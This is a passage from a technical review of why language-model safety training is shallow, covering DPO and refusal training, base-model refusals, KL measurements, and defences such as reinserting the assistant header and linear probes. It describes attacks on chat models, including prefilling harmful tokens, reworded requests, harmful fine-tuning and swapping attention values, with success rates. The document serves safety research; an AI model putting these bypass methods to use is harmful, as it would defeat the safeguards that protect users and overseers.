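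The few harmful answers that do occur can receive large penalties, so they may have a disproportionate effect on training. But a single penalty for the whole answer makes all of it less likely. It doesn't identify the token where the model should have stopped, or what it should have written from there.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) indirectly supports the argument. In one training environment where models can pick up harmful behaviour, the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B did so, while chat models of the same size showed little or none. The paper attributes this to safety training making harmful samples rare, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does. A penalty would likewise have few harmful samples to act on. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), researchers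 had to insert unsafe reasoning into the training samples so that models could practise recovering from it.

The argument is weaker if developers also train on disguised requests. Reworded AdvBench requests had an average success rate of 47% against Llama 2 7B. At that rate, 10,000 samples would contain about 4,700 harmful answers instead of 10 or fewer. So the shortage of harmful answers in reinforcement learning depends on the choice of prompts and is avoidable.

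### What rejected answers teach

Preference data are the clearest exception to the claim that training leaves out harmful completions. In DPO, each example can contain a harmful query $x$, a refusal $r$ as the preferred answer and a harmful answer $h$ as the rejected one. The loss for one example is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right).$$

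Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before DPO. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two answers. The probability of the harmful answer is a product over its tokens, so

$$\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(h_t\mid x,h_{<t}).$$

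Each term after the first has part of a harmful answer in its context. With 3,000 examples and harmful answers of 300 tokens each, training covers 897,000 such contexts, whereas refusal training covered none.

In those contexts, however, training only lowers the probability of the particular token that came next in the rejected answer. It raises the probability of refusal tokens only at the start of the answer or after the beginning of a refusal. After 50 tokens of $h$, no term in the loss rewards the model for switching to "I can't continue with this". The probability taken from the rejected token may go to a refusal or to another word that continues the same instructions.

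In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) placed harmful openings before refusals and measured how likely the refusal's tokens were over the first 100 positions. After DPO training that used harmful answers as bad examples, these tokens were less likely on average than in the original model. The training had therefore made recovery from a harmful opening less likely.

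Zhao and colleagues trace part of the problem to the size of the updates. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. The gradient then carries the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$

At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero and the weight is 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, the value that Zhao and colleagues used, the weight is below 0.007 once $\Delta$ reaches 10. From then on the example barely changes the model, whichever tokens increased $\Delta$. Making the harmful answer less likely also increases $\Delta$, so the loss can fall without the model becoming much more likely to refuse.

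Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that late tokens give a weak training signal in rejected answers as well as in refusals, because a model can largely predict them from the preceding text. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but in the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off around 0.5. The proof therefore applies to real text only approximately.

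Two comparisons suggest that rejected answers don't make up for the missing refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO on ordinary pairs left models clearly more vulnerable to prefilled text than DPO on data that also placed refusals after harmful openings. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes training models to refuse partway through harmful answers, and reports a test of DPO on Llama 3 70B with the same harmful answers. DPO lowered the success rates of most attacks but did not help against CodeAttack, where the harm appears only after the answer has begun.

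Preference data also don't always contain a harmful answer. In the experiments in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), two chat models each wrote a pair of answers to every unsafe prompt, and an automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. For those pairs, a scoring model chose the preferred refusal, and the other refusal became the rejected answer.

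DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The model represents two refusals so similarly that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other, which makes other responses more likely. In a single-word example from the same paper, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Discarding the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop in refusals.

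### Refusing without the matching data

The data explanation also has to account for refusals that don't come from safety data. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless ones. Qi and colleagues found similar evidence in other models. Without any safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their requests and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. Some of the remaining answers may have been useless output rather than refusals.

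Base models may refuse requests because modern pretraining text contains refusals written by earlier chatbots. Two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, appeared after ChatGPT, and readers pointed out that their developers may have filtered the pretraining text or added synthetic text. This explanation is less likely for LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half the requests, usually in short, blunt sentences unlike a chatbot's. Pythia 12B, an older open model with well-documented training text, refused 13%. Base models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so the exact rates matter less than whether the models refuse at all.

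Fine-tuning may build on whatever already makes base models refuse. For Qwen and Gemma, Kissane and colleagues found that removing the chat model's refusal direction from the base model's activations almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The same procedure failed on LLaMA 1, where fine-tuning seems to have changed more.

Models may also learn to refuse early during pretraining, in which case safety data reinforce an existing habit. Qi and colleagues note that people who write example answers would find it unnatural to give part of the harmful help and then refuse. In most internet text, too, someone who objects to a request probably says so at once. The base-model experiment can't confirm that the habit comes from pretraining, because its scoring checked for refusal phrases only at the start of an answer.

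Training without queries poses a stronger challenge. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned base models on answers alone, each preceded only by a marker for the assistant's turn. They added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* collection to sets of 1,000 ordinary answers, then tested the models on harmful requests in the normal dialogue format.

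The models recognised and refused harmful requests at rates approaching those of models trained on full pairs, although they needed more refusals in training. They were about as likely as the other models to refuse harmless requests by mistake. The refusals hinted at what to refuse because they explained the safety policy behind them, but no example showed a harmful query leading to a refusal.

Counted the same way that gave 3,000 harmful queries and no harmful completions, this training covers neither. If coverage determined behaviour, the models should have had no particular resistance to harmful queries. The absence of harmful completions from the data therefore can't explain on its own why models continue them. The answers still carried information about position, because every refusal came directly after the assistant marker. Models may already learn much of what to refuse during pretraining,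 so fine-tuning may mainly teach them how a refusal sounds and where in an answer it belongs.

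## Why training changes mostly the first tokens of a completion

Safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a completion, even though a 100-token refusal adds 100 terms to the loss. Qi and colleagues reported this in June 2024, and most later work on the subject starts from their measurements. The missing examples explain why a model gets no practice at stopping halfway, but not why training has so uneven an effect on the tokens it does cover.

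### Measuring the change token by token

One way to see where fine-tuning changed a model is to compare the chat model with the base model it came from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart their probabilities for the next token are. If $P$ is the chat model's distribution and $Q$ the base model's, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. It is large when the chat model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

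Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 4%, the divergence is 2.92 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, the divergence is 0.02.

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between the chat model and the base model along harmful answers. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. They then gave both models each request with the first $k-1$ tokens of its harmful answer and compared their predictions for token $k$. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. So a short way into a harmful answer, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

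*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5, so training changed later tokens too, but less.

The divergence also reflects changes unrelated to safety, because a chat model differs from its base model in tone and layout. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, they found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. So a high divergence late in an answer is weak evidence of a safeguard there, though a low one is better evidence that fine-tuning added little.

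### The shortcut

Qi and colleagues tested how much a refusal phrase by itself reduces harmful answers, which may help explain why training changes little beyond the opening. They gave base models the first words of the answer and let them continue. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
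| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models learn in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Starting the Llama 2 base model's response with the longest refusal phrase tested lowers its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%. If fine-tuning makes the model open with that phrase, changes at later tokens can lower the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

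The same thing is visible in the probability of a harmful answer $h$, which is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never gives the harmful answer unaided but always finishes it once someone supplies the first token. A test that lets the model write its own opening can't distinguish this model from one that would also stop after a harmful opening.

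The table shows that the shortcut would work. The KL curve is the evidence that training actually produces it, but the curve covers only harmful answers. A matching curve for refusals would show whether the later words of a refusal also stay close to what the base model would have written.

### What happens when the opening fails

If the safeguard depends mostly on a completion's first few tokens, prefilling a few harmful tokens should be enough to remove it, and prefilling more should make little difference. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from near zero to 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens accounted for about three-quarters of the total rise.

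The percentages depend heavily on the test. Bach and colleagues prefilled answers to AdvBench requests and got 23.0% for the same Llama 2 chat model, but 90.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 96.1% for Qwen 3 8B. I trust the shape of the curve more than any single percentage.

The opening of an answer can fail even without prefilling. Software picks each token partly at random, and an unlucky first token can lead to a harmful answer because little else prevents one. When Qi and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly while varying the randomness, they got harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests and 84.3% of those in MaliciousInstruct.

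Shallow alignment also helps explain why further fine-tuning undoes safety training so quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, when the model had seen each example about four times.

The loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it, so a token with probability 0.001 contributes 6.9 and a token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.7. The chat model assigns very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, but not to the rest of it. Fine-tuning therefore acts fastest on the first few tokens, where safety training had its main effect. The measured loss and gradient were largest at those tokens, and the predictions there moved furthest from the original chat model's.

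To test this, the researchers changed the fine-tuning loss to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original chat model's, while constraining later tokens only loosely. After training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% for Llama 2, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss, and 1.9% for Gemma, compared with 81.6%.

The constraint also helped when the new data were harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, a summarisation dataset, raised Llama 2's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Constrained fine-tuning raised it to 3.2%, and the resulting model summarised almost as well. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the constraint lowered Llama 2's accuracy by about four points. These experiments are stronger evidence than the KL curve because they intervene on the opening tokens instead of only measuring them.

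### Predictable tokens teach little

None of this explains why training on a whole refusal should leave its later tokens alone. Lyu and colleagues derive an answer from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to carry on in whatever direction the text is already going. Formally, a base model has this property on a dataset if, for every text and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which it is almost certain of the next token:

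$$p_\theta(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\quad\text{for all }t>t_c.$$

Their first proposition is that small changes to the weights barely affect a near-certain prediction. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When a token's score changes, its probability $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. If $C$ limits how fast the scores change with the weights, the gradient of the late predictions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

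The second proposition applies this to training. The losses for imitation and DPO both consist of log-probabilities of single tokens. For imitation, on answers of at most $T$ tokens, everything after $t_c$ contributes at most

$$(T-t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient for an example. This shrinks to nothing as $\epsilon$ does, leaving the opening tokens to dominate. DPO has a similar bound that covers both the refusal and the rejected answer. After one step of training, the late predictions have hardly moved and are still nearly certain, so the next step is weak there too. For a small enough learning rate and a fixed number of steps, the late predictions end up close to where they began.

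The bound rules out very little because of the size of $\epsilon$. At the average probability of about 0.5 that Lyu and colleagues measured, it becomes $2C$ for every late token. Imitation pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of $1-p$, so at an average probability of 0.5, the average push is half the maximum. A 100-token refusal has perhaps five opening tokens and 95 later ones. Judging only by the size of the pushes, the later tokens could supply most of the gradient.

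A weaker version of the argument may still hold. If the refusals in the training data continue much as the base model would have continued them, different examples push the later tokens towards different wordings, and these pushes largely cancel. Nearly every example, however, pushes the opening towards "I cannot" or something like it. Training would then change mostly the opening, even if the later tokens were not nearly certain. Checking this would require measuring how far the gradients from different examples agree at each token position.

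Under autoregressive consistency, a model follows the direction of the recent text, so harmful text should redirect it anywhere in a completion, even after a long refusal. Shallow alignment doesn't imply this. Lyu and colleagues cut off refusals at random points, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B, and ten harmful tokens were often enough.

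The scoring again searches for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. This probably inflates these rates, because a model that has already refused may return to safe advice without refusing again. Still, forced text seems to get these two chat models out of a refusal fairly easily, which is a concern for any safeguard that depends on the model staying in one. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) models refusal as an absorbing state, meaning one that a model never leaves after entering it, and studies how training could produce such a state.

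### Do gradients weaken with position?

Bach and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which applies to any token-by-token training. They argue that early tokens get a stronger gradient because they have shorter chains of dependence, while the gradient for later tokens is diluted as it passes through a longer context. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so weights that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token mostly affects its own term.

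Weaker learning at later positions is a less convincing explanation of shallow safety training. Pretraining uses the same loss, yet produces models that predict later tokens better than early ones. If distance from the start weakened learning so much, it is hard to see how models could learn to keep a long program or argument coherent. Bach and colleagues define the gradient's size at each position, but their evidence is the KL curve and a count of base-favoured tokens, which the base model rates as more probable than the chat model does.

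They counted about 45 such tokens at the earliest positions and 35 from position 15 onwards in harmful contexts, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They read the later ones as a sign of unfinished training. But a count above zero doesn't show that training is unfinished. Probabilities sum to one, so if two models assign different probabilities, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does.

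Their most interesting experiment lowers the score of each token that is more likely under the base model than under the fine-tuned model, in proportion to the gap between the two, as the text is generated. With four prefilled tokens, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most measures of general ability changed little. The penalty amplifies differences that fine-tuning had already made, so fine-tuning must have left some tendency towards safety after the opening, but one too weak to prevent the attacks by itself. Four tokens is still close to the start of the completion, so this result is weak evidence about position 100.

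### Where the model decides whether to do harm

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical analysis of RLHF, where the model learns from its own answers. Each finished answer gets a harm score between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)]+D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts and the second term keeps the model close to its base version. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm score after the first $t$ tokens, if the model writes the rest. The gradient of expected harm is then

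$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The covariance is taken over the possible choices of token $t$, so it is zero if they all lead to the same expected harm. Safety training then provides no signal at that position.

A model might open with "I" 90% of the time and then always refuse, and otherwise open with "Sure" and always give a harmful answer. Its expected harm is 0.1 before the first token, then 0 after "I" or 1 after "Sure". Later tokens can't change this, so the whole training signal comes from the first token. Young defines the harm horizon as the last position that can affect the outcome, and proves that the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero beyond it.

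Now suppose that the same model, after opening with "Sure", backs out at token 50 one time in five. The first token then accounts for 78% of the variation in harm and token 50 for the other 22%. Young shows that a position's gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the variation it accounts for, so token 50, which would get no training signal if the model never backed out, can now get one. The model can then learn to back out more often.

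The horizon therefore depends on the model's current behavior as well as on the text. This dependence makes the theorem close to a formal version of the coverage problem in reinforcement learning.

It is unclear whether real models have a sharp horizon. Llama 2 gave harmful answers in 57% of cases after 40 harmful tokens, but this average could arise because some openings always lead to harm and others never do, or because most openings can go either way. Sampling many continuations from the same opening would distinguish these cases.

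A model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening also shifts later predictions. Young argues that these later shifts do not affect harm, which follows almost by definition, since harm is already settled beyond the horizon. But this leads to the useful prediction that a chat model may differ from its base model late in a harmful answer and still be no more likely than the base model to switch to a refusal.

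Zhao and colleagues' DPO result fits this explanation, since training made refusals after harmful openings less likely. Bach and colleagues' penalty experiment counts against it, at least a few tokens into the completion.

### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Training it covers | Main assumption | Where the change should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Imitation and DPO | The base model is nearly certain of later tokens | Where the training answer surprises the base model |
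| Bach and colleagues | Any token-by-token training | Gradients weaken as the context grows | At the earliest positions, whatever the text |
| Young | Reinforcement learning with one score per answer | Early tokens settle whether the answer is harmful | Where the model settles whether to do harm |

In an ordinary refusal, the opening is early, surprising and decisive, so these explanations all predict the same thing. Telling them apart requires a case where the decision comes later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before it decides and replies. The divergence between the trained and untrained models spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. That fits Young's explanation and probably that of Lyu and colleagues, but it doesn't fit a rule that the earliest tokens always change most.

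The pattern also appears in models that don't write from left to right. *A2D* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of an answer over many steps and in any order. In existing models of this kind, the divergence was strong in the early steps and collapsed in the middle and later ones, whatever the order. The divergence may therefore depend on how much of the answer already exists, which fits an explanation based on consistency or on early decisions better than one based on distance from the first word.

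Training can also change a completion beyond its first tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make models reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout answers on safety data and low divergence on general data. This doesn't contradict Young, since reasoning can spread the decision over many tokens. High divergence throughout an answer also doesn't show that a model can recover from harmful text.

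*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the view that the loss alone is responsible. It used DPO to train three models whose safeguards had been removed, either in the standard way or in three stages from easy to hard examples. Both versions used the same data and form of loss, but in the staged version the current model became the reference model at the start of each stage.

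They then measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of tokens in unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. A drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even standard DPO changed the model a good deal at later positions. Yet prefilled text still succeeded against the standard models 34% to 60% of the time, so making a particular harmful wording unlikely did not reliably lead to a refusal.

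Prefill attacks succeeded less often against the staged version, at rates of 15% to 29%. This is probably in part because replacing the reference model resets the gap that makes DPO examples lose their influence. For Qwen3 8B, the attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time after standard DPO. Gradually adding harder examples without replacing the reference lowered this to 44.6%, and replacing the reference while using shuffled examples in each stage lowered it to 43.0%. Combining gradually harder examples with a new reference lowered it to 23.5%.

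Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation goes. That looks too strong for DPO. The gradient formula applies to answers the model samples itself, while DPO trains on harmful answers that someone else supplied, including their later tokens.

### Is the cause the data or the objective?

Qi and colleagues gave two reasons why training changes mostly the first tokens. The training data lacks refusals that come after harmful openings, and the training process doesn't account for how far into the completion a token is. The proof by Lyu and colleagues covers ordinary safety data. If a refusal comes after 50 tokens of harmful text, their assumption fails where the refusal starts, because the base model predicts more harmful text there. The loss and gradient are therefore large at that point, even though the loss function is the same.

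Young attributes the problem to the training objective and would add a penalty at every position for failing to switch to a refusal after harmful text. But computing that penalty requires harmful partial answers, and Young presents it as a theoretical basis for the kind of recovery training that Qi and colleagues tried. An objective is a loss averaged over a set of contexts, so adding contexts also changes the objective, and much of the disagreement is about what to call the same fix.

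If Young is right, some kinds of better data still wouldn't extend the training to later tokens, including more harmful queries, more careful refusals and a more accurate harm score. In the example where the first token determines whether the completion is harmful, ten times as many samples would give a better estimate of the gradient at token 1, but the gradient at token 50 would still be zero. A perfect judge of harm wouldn't change this, because it would only score completions from a model that never changes course after the first token.

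Supplying the right contexts also risks harming the model's other abilities. The risk is greater when the base model is less inclined to break off a harmful answer, because training then has to change the model more. In Young's solution, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a refusal at each position. Raising the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 50% takes a log-odds shift of 6.9, and raising it from one in a million to 50% takes 13.8.

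However, token depth can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues restored refusals deep into a harmful answer just by inserting a new assistant header.

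## How the dialogue format ties refusal to the start of a turn

In refusal training, the refusal never follows directly on the user's words. The chat template puts the assistant header between them, and the header is the same in every example. If $a$ stands for the header's tokens, the loss on the first token of a refusal is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r_1\mid x,a).$$

The model predicts the first token of its reply at the last header token, so information about the request has to reach that position to affect the prediction. Safety fine-tuning trains this step on many different requests, but the same few tokens always come just before the refusal.

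The header also comes before helpful answers, so it can't signal refusal by itself, unlike the neutral phrase that Kim and Kim tied to refusal by putting it before every safety answer. Training has to make the model's first word after the header depend on whether the request is harmful. In *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, Llama 3 8B gives "I", the usual first word of its refusals, an average probability of 0.95 right after the header on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first word is "Here", at 0.26.

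Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, show something similar. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared these models' activations when they ended up refusing with those when they ended up complying. The two groups of activations were far apart at the first token of the thinking, moved closer together through the middle, and separated again as the thinking ended.

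### Where the first word gets its information

A model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through attention heads, and each layer has many of them. At a given token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that token and those before it, then adds up their vectors, called values, in proportion to those weights. The header tokens after a query can therefore hold information about the query, but the markers before it can't.

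Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested how far six chat models rely on the header when they decide whether to refuse. They used two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. For each head they measured $\alpha_R$, the average share of attention that the last header token gives to a region $R$ (either the user's text or the header), and took the difference:

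$$\delta_R=\alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}-\alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}.$$

Harmful requests shifted attention from the user's text to the header. In Llama 3 8B, the average change was $-0.05$ for the user's text and $+0.045$ for the header. One of its heads focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request but on the word "assistant" in the header in a harmful one. In Llama 2, attention to the user's text fell by 0.178, but only 0.025 of that went to the header. Most of the rest went to the first token of the input, which often receives attention when a head has no useful information to collect.

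Attention weights don't reveal whether the information a head collects makes any difference. So while a model processed a harmful request, the researchers replaced some of the values available to the last header token with values from a harmless request. They did this either for the user's text or for the other header tokens. A classifier that predicted compliance from the final activations, with 98.7% accuracy, supplied a score $m$. With $x^-$ for the harmful request and $x^+$ for the harmless one, the effect of a swap is

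$$\frac{m(x^-\text{ after the swap})-m(x^-)}{m(x^+)-m(x^-)}.$$

The measure is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the harmful request now scores like a harmless one. Swapping the header's values in a small number of heads had a substantial effect. Swapping the values of the user's text had much less effect, and in most models the difference remained large no matter how many heads the researchers included.

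The models still use what the user wrote, since the header's information about harm can only come from the request. A swap confined to the user's text leaves that information in the header. The last header token apparently gets this information from the header tokens just before it, rather than directly from the request, and may get other information the same way. Comparing refusal with a decision unrelated to safety, such as which language to answer in, would show whether refusal depends on the header more than other choices do.

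Leong and colleagues then kept the header's harmless values in place while the models answered requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The models complied about as often as, or more often than, they did under three established attacks. Against Llama 3 8B, the best of those attacks succeeded 56.6% of the time, and the swap succeeded notably more often. One answer began by announcing a simple maths problem, apparently left over from the harmless request, and then answered the harmful one. The header's values had changed how the answer began, but the model still took the answer's subject from the user's text.

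Part of the header's role may come from its position. In a small case study with Gemma 2 2B, the researchers ended a harmful and a harmless request with the same quotation mark. The activations at that mark also affected whether the model refused, much as those at the header did. Perhaps any token with little meaning of its own can store information about the request it follows.

### Inserting the header again

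Zhang and colleagues used the header to build a safeguard that doesn't change the model's weights. At regular intervals, their software copies the unfinished answer, adds a new assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens after it. If those tokens contain a refusal, the refusal replaces the rest of the answer. If not, the software discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

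After 500 tokens of prefilled harmful text, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused. With a new header, it refused in 90.8% of cases on AdvBench, 85.0% on JailbreakBench, 79.2% on HEx-PHI and 93.6% on StrongREJECT. Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing over 95% of AdvBench cases at the same depth, and refused at least 90% on all four sets at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

The scoring probably exaggerates the improvement a little, because refusals that open a new turn usually use the standard wording that the keyword search detects. But that can't explain a rise from under 2% to around 80% or 90%.

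The Claude result has a different weakness. Outsiders can't insert tokens into Claude's template, so the researchers sent a second assistant message after the prefilled one. It contained only the word "assistant", because the interface rejects empty messages. They assume this produced a new header. If Anthropic's software merges consecutive assistant messages into one turn, Claude received no new header, only an extra word at the end of its own text. Refusals did return, but it isn't certain why.

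A model that refuses after a new header could be refusing the harmful query without taking account of its own half-written answer. The query is still in the context, and the header puts the model back in the position where it normally refuses such queries.

The experiments with disguised AdvBench requests, in which the model writes the harmful answer itself, suggest that the answer does matter. The researchers checked the answer every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful only if no check led to a refusal. The table gives the average success rate over the four programs used to disguise the requests. In the last column, each check asked the model whether its answer so far was harmful.

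| Model | No checks | New header | Question about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 62.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 35.0% |

When one of these attacks worked, the model did not refuse after the disguised query and the original header. It often did refuse once some harmful text and a second header were added, so the harmful text probably contributed. Another possible explanation is that the disguise works best at the first header, which the program had in effect tuned it for, and is less effective later.

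Repeated checks also give a model many chances to refuse, but headers don't trigger refusals indiscriminately. With the same safeguard on, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 0.6% of the questions in each of seven ordinary benchmarks, and 6.2% of the harmless but alarming-looking questions in XSTest.

### What the header's tokens reveal about the answer

Zhang and colleagues used linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to find out what information those activations contain at an inserted header. They trained the probes on about 20,000 harmless conversations and 10,000 harmful ones. Every 25 tokens, up to token 500, they temporarily inserted a header and recorded the activations at one of its tokens. For comparison, they also recorded the activations at the last token of the answer.

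On conversations held back from training, probes on header tokens were more than 99.5% accurate in every model family, and probes on the last written token were consistently less accurate. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, harmful and harmless cases overlapped at depth zero. As the answers got longer, the cases separated at the inserted header but became more mixed at the last written token. The header's activations therefore seem to combine evidence of harm from the completion and the query.

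A header token is easier to probe for harm partly because it is always the same token. The last written token varies from text to text, so a probe has to separate signs of harm from other differences between the tokens. An inserted newline is also the same every time, so it is a good control for this advantage. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on a newline did worse than probes on header tokens, so being the same every time doesn't fully explain why header tokens work better.

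The researchers also compared the header's parts. The word "assistant" often gave the best result, sometimes better than the last token of the full header. Inserting only this word or only the end-of-turn token worked far better than inserting only a newline.

All the harmful training text came from a single GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, while the harmless text came from other collections, so a probe could score well by recognising that model's style. The prefilled tests don't rule this out, since the same GPT model wrote the prefilled text. The disguised queries are a better test because each model wrote its own harmful answers. On those queries, the probes reduced the average success rate to between 1.5% and 5%, so they must detect more than the GPT model's style.

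The signal that makes probes highly accurate at the header can also be present in the rest of the answer. Leong and colleagues found that probes trained on Llama 3 8B's header could classify the first 50 tokens of an answer fairly well, at least in the middle layers.

The signal at the header does not always lead to a refusal. On a DeepSeek reasoning model, inserting a header restored refusals less reliably, although the probe still flagged nearly all of the harmful answers. In Gemma 2, by contrast, features associated with refusal were almost inactive during a harmful answer, then spiked at the new header, especially at the word "model" (Gemma's equivalent of "assistant") and the line break after it. The Gemma 2 demonstration used one prompt and a tool built for the base model rather than the chat model.

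### A learned trigger or a fresh start?

One of two possible explanations for why a new header brings refusals back is that the header is a learned trigger. Under this explanation, training has caused the model to combine evidence of harm at the header's tokens and switch to a refusal if there is enough of it, wherever those tokens appear.

Alternatively, the header may work by closing the old turn. The model can then judge the harmful text as a finished message before starting a new one, instead of having to complete it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that models tend to continue in whatever direction the text is going. If so, this explanation would make sense, because a new turn is one of the few places where a change of direction is natural.

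The readings make different predictions about what should happen after a harmful opening.

| Text inserted after the opening | If the header is a trigger | If closing the turn matters |
|---|---|---|
| The full header | Refusals return | Refusals return |
| The word "assistant" alone, with the turn left open | Refusals return | Few refusals |
| A new turn, marked only in ordinary words | Few refusals | Refusals return |

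The main experiment can't show whether refusal depends on ending the turn or on the familiar tokens themselves. For Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the header that Zhang and colleagues inserted begins with an end-of-turn token, so it does both at once. Their tests of single tokens come closer to separating the two explanations. The word "assistant" did well without ending the turn, which favours the familiar tokens as the trigger, but the end-of-turn token also did well. Those tests measured how accurately a probe could detect harm, though, and a model can represent harm internally without refusing.

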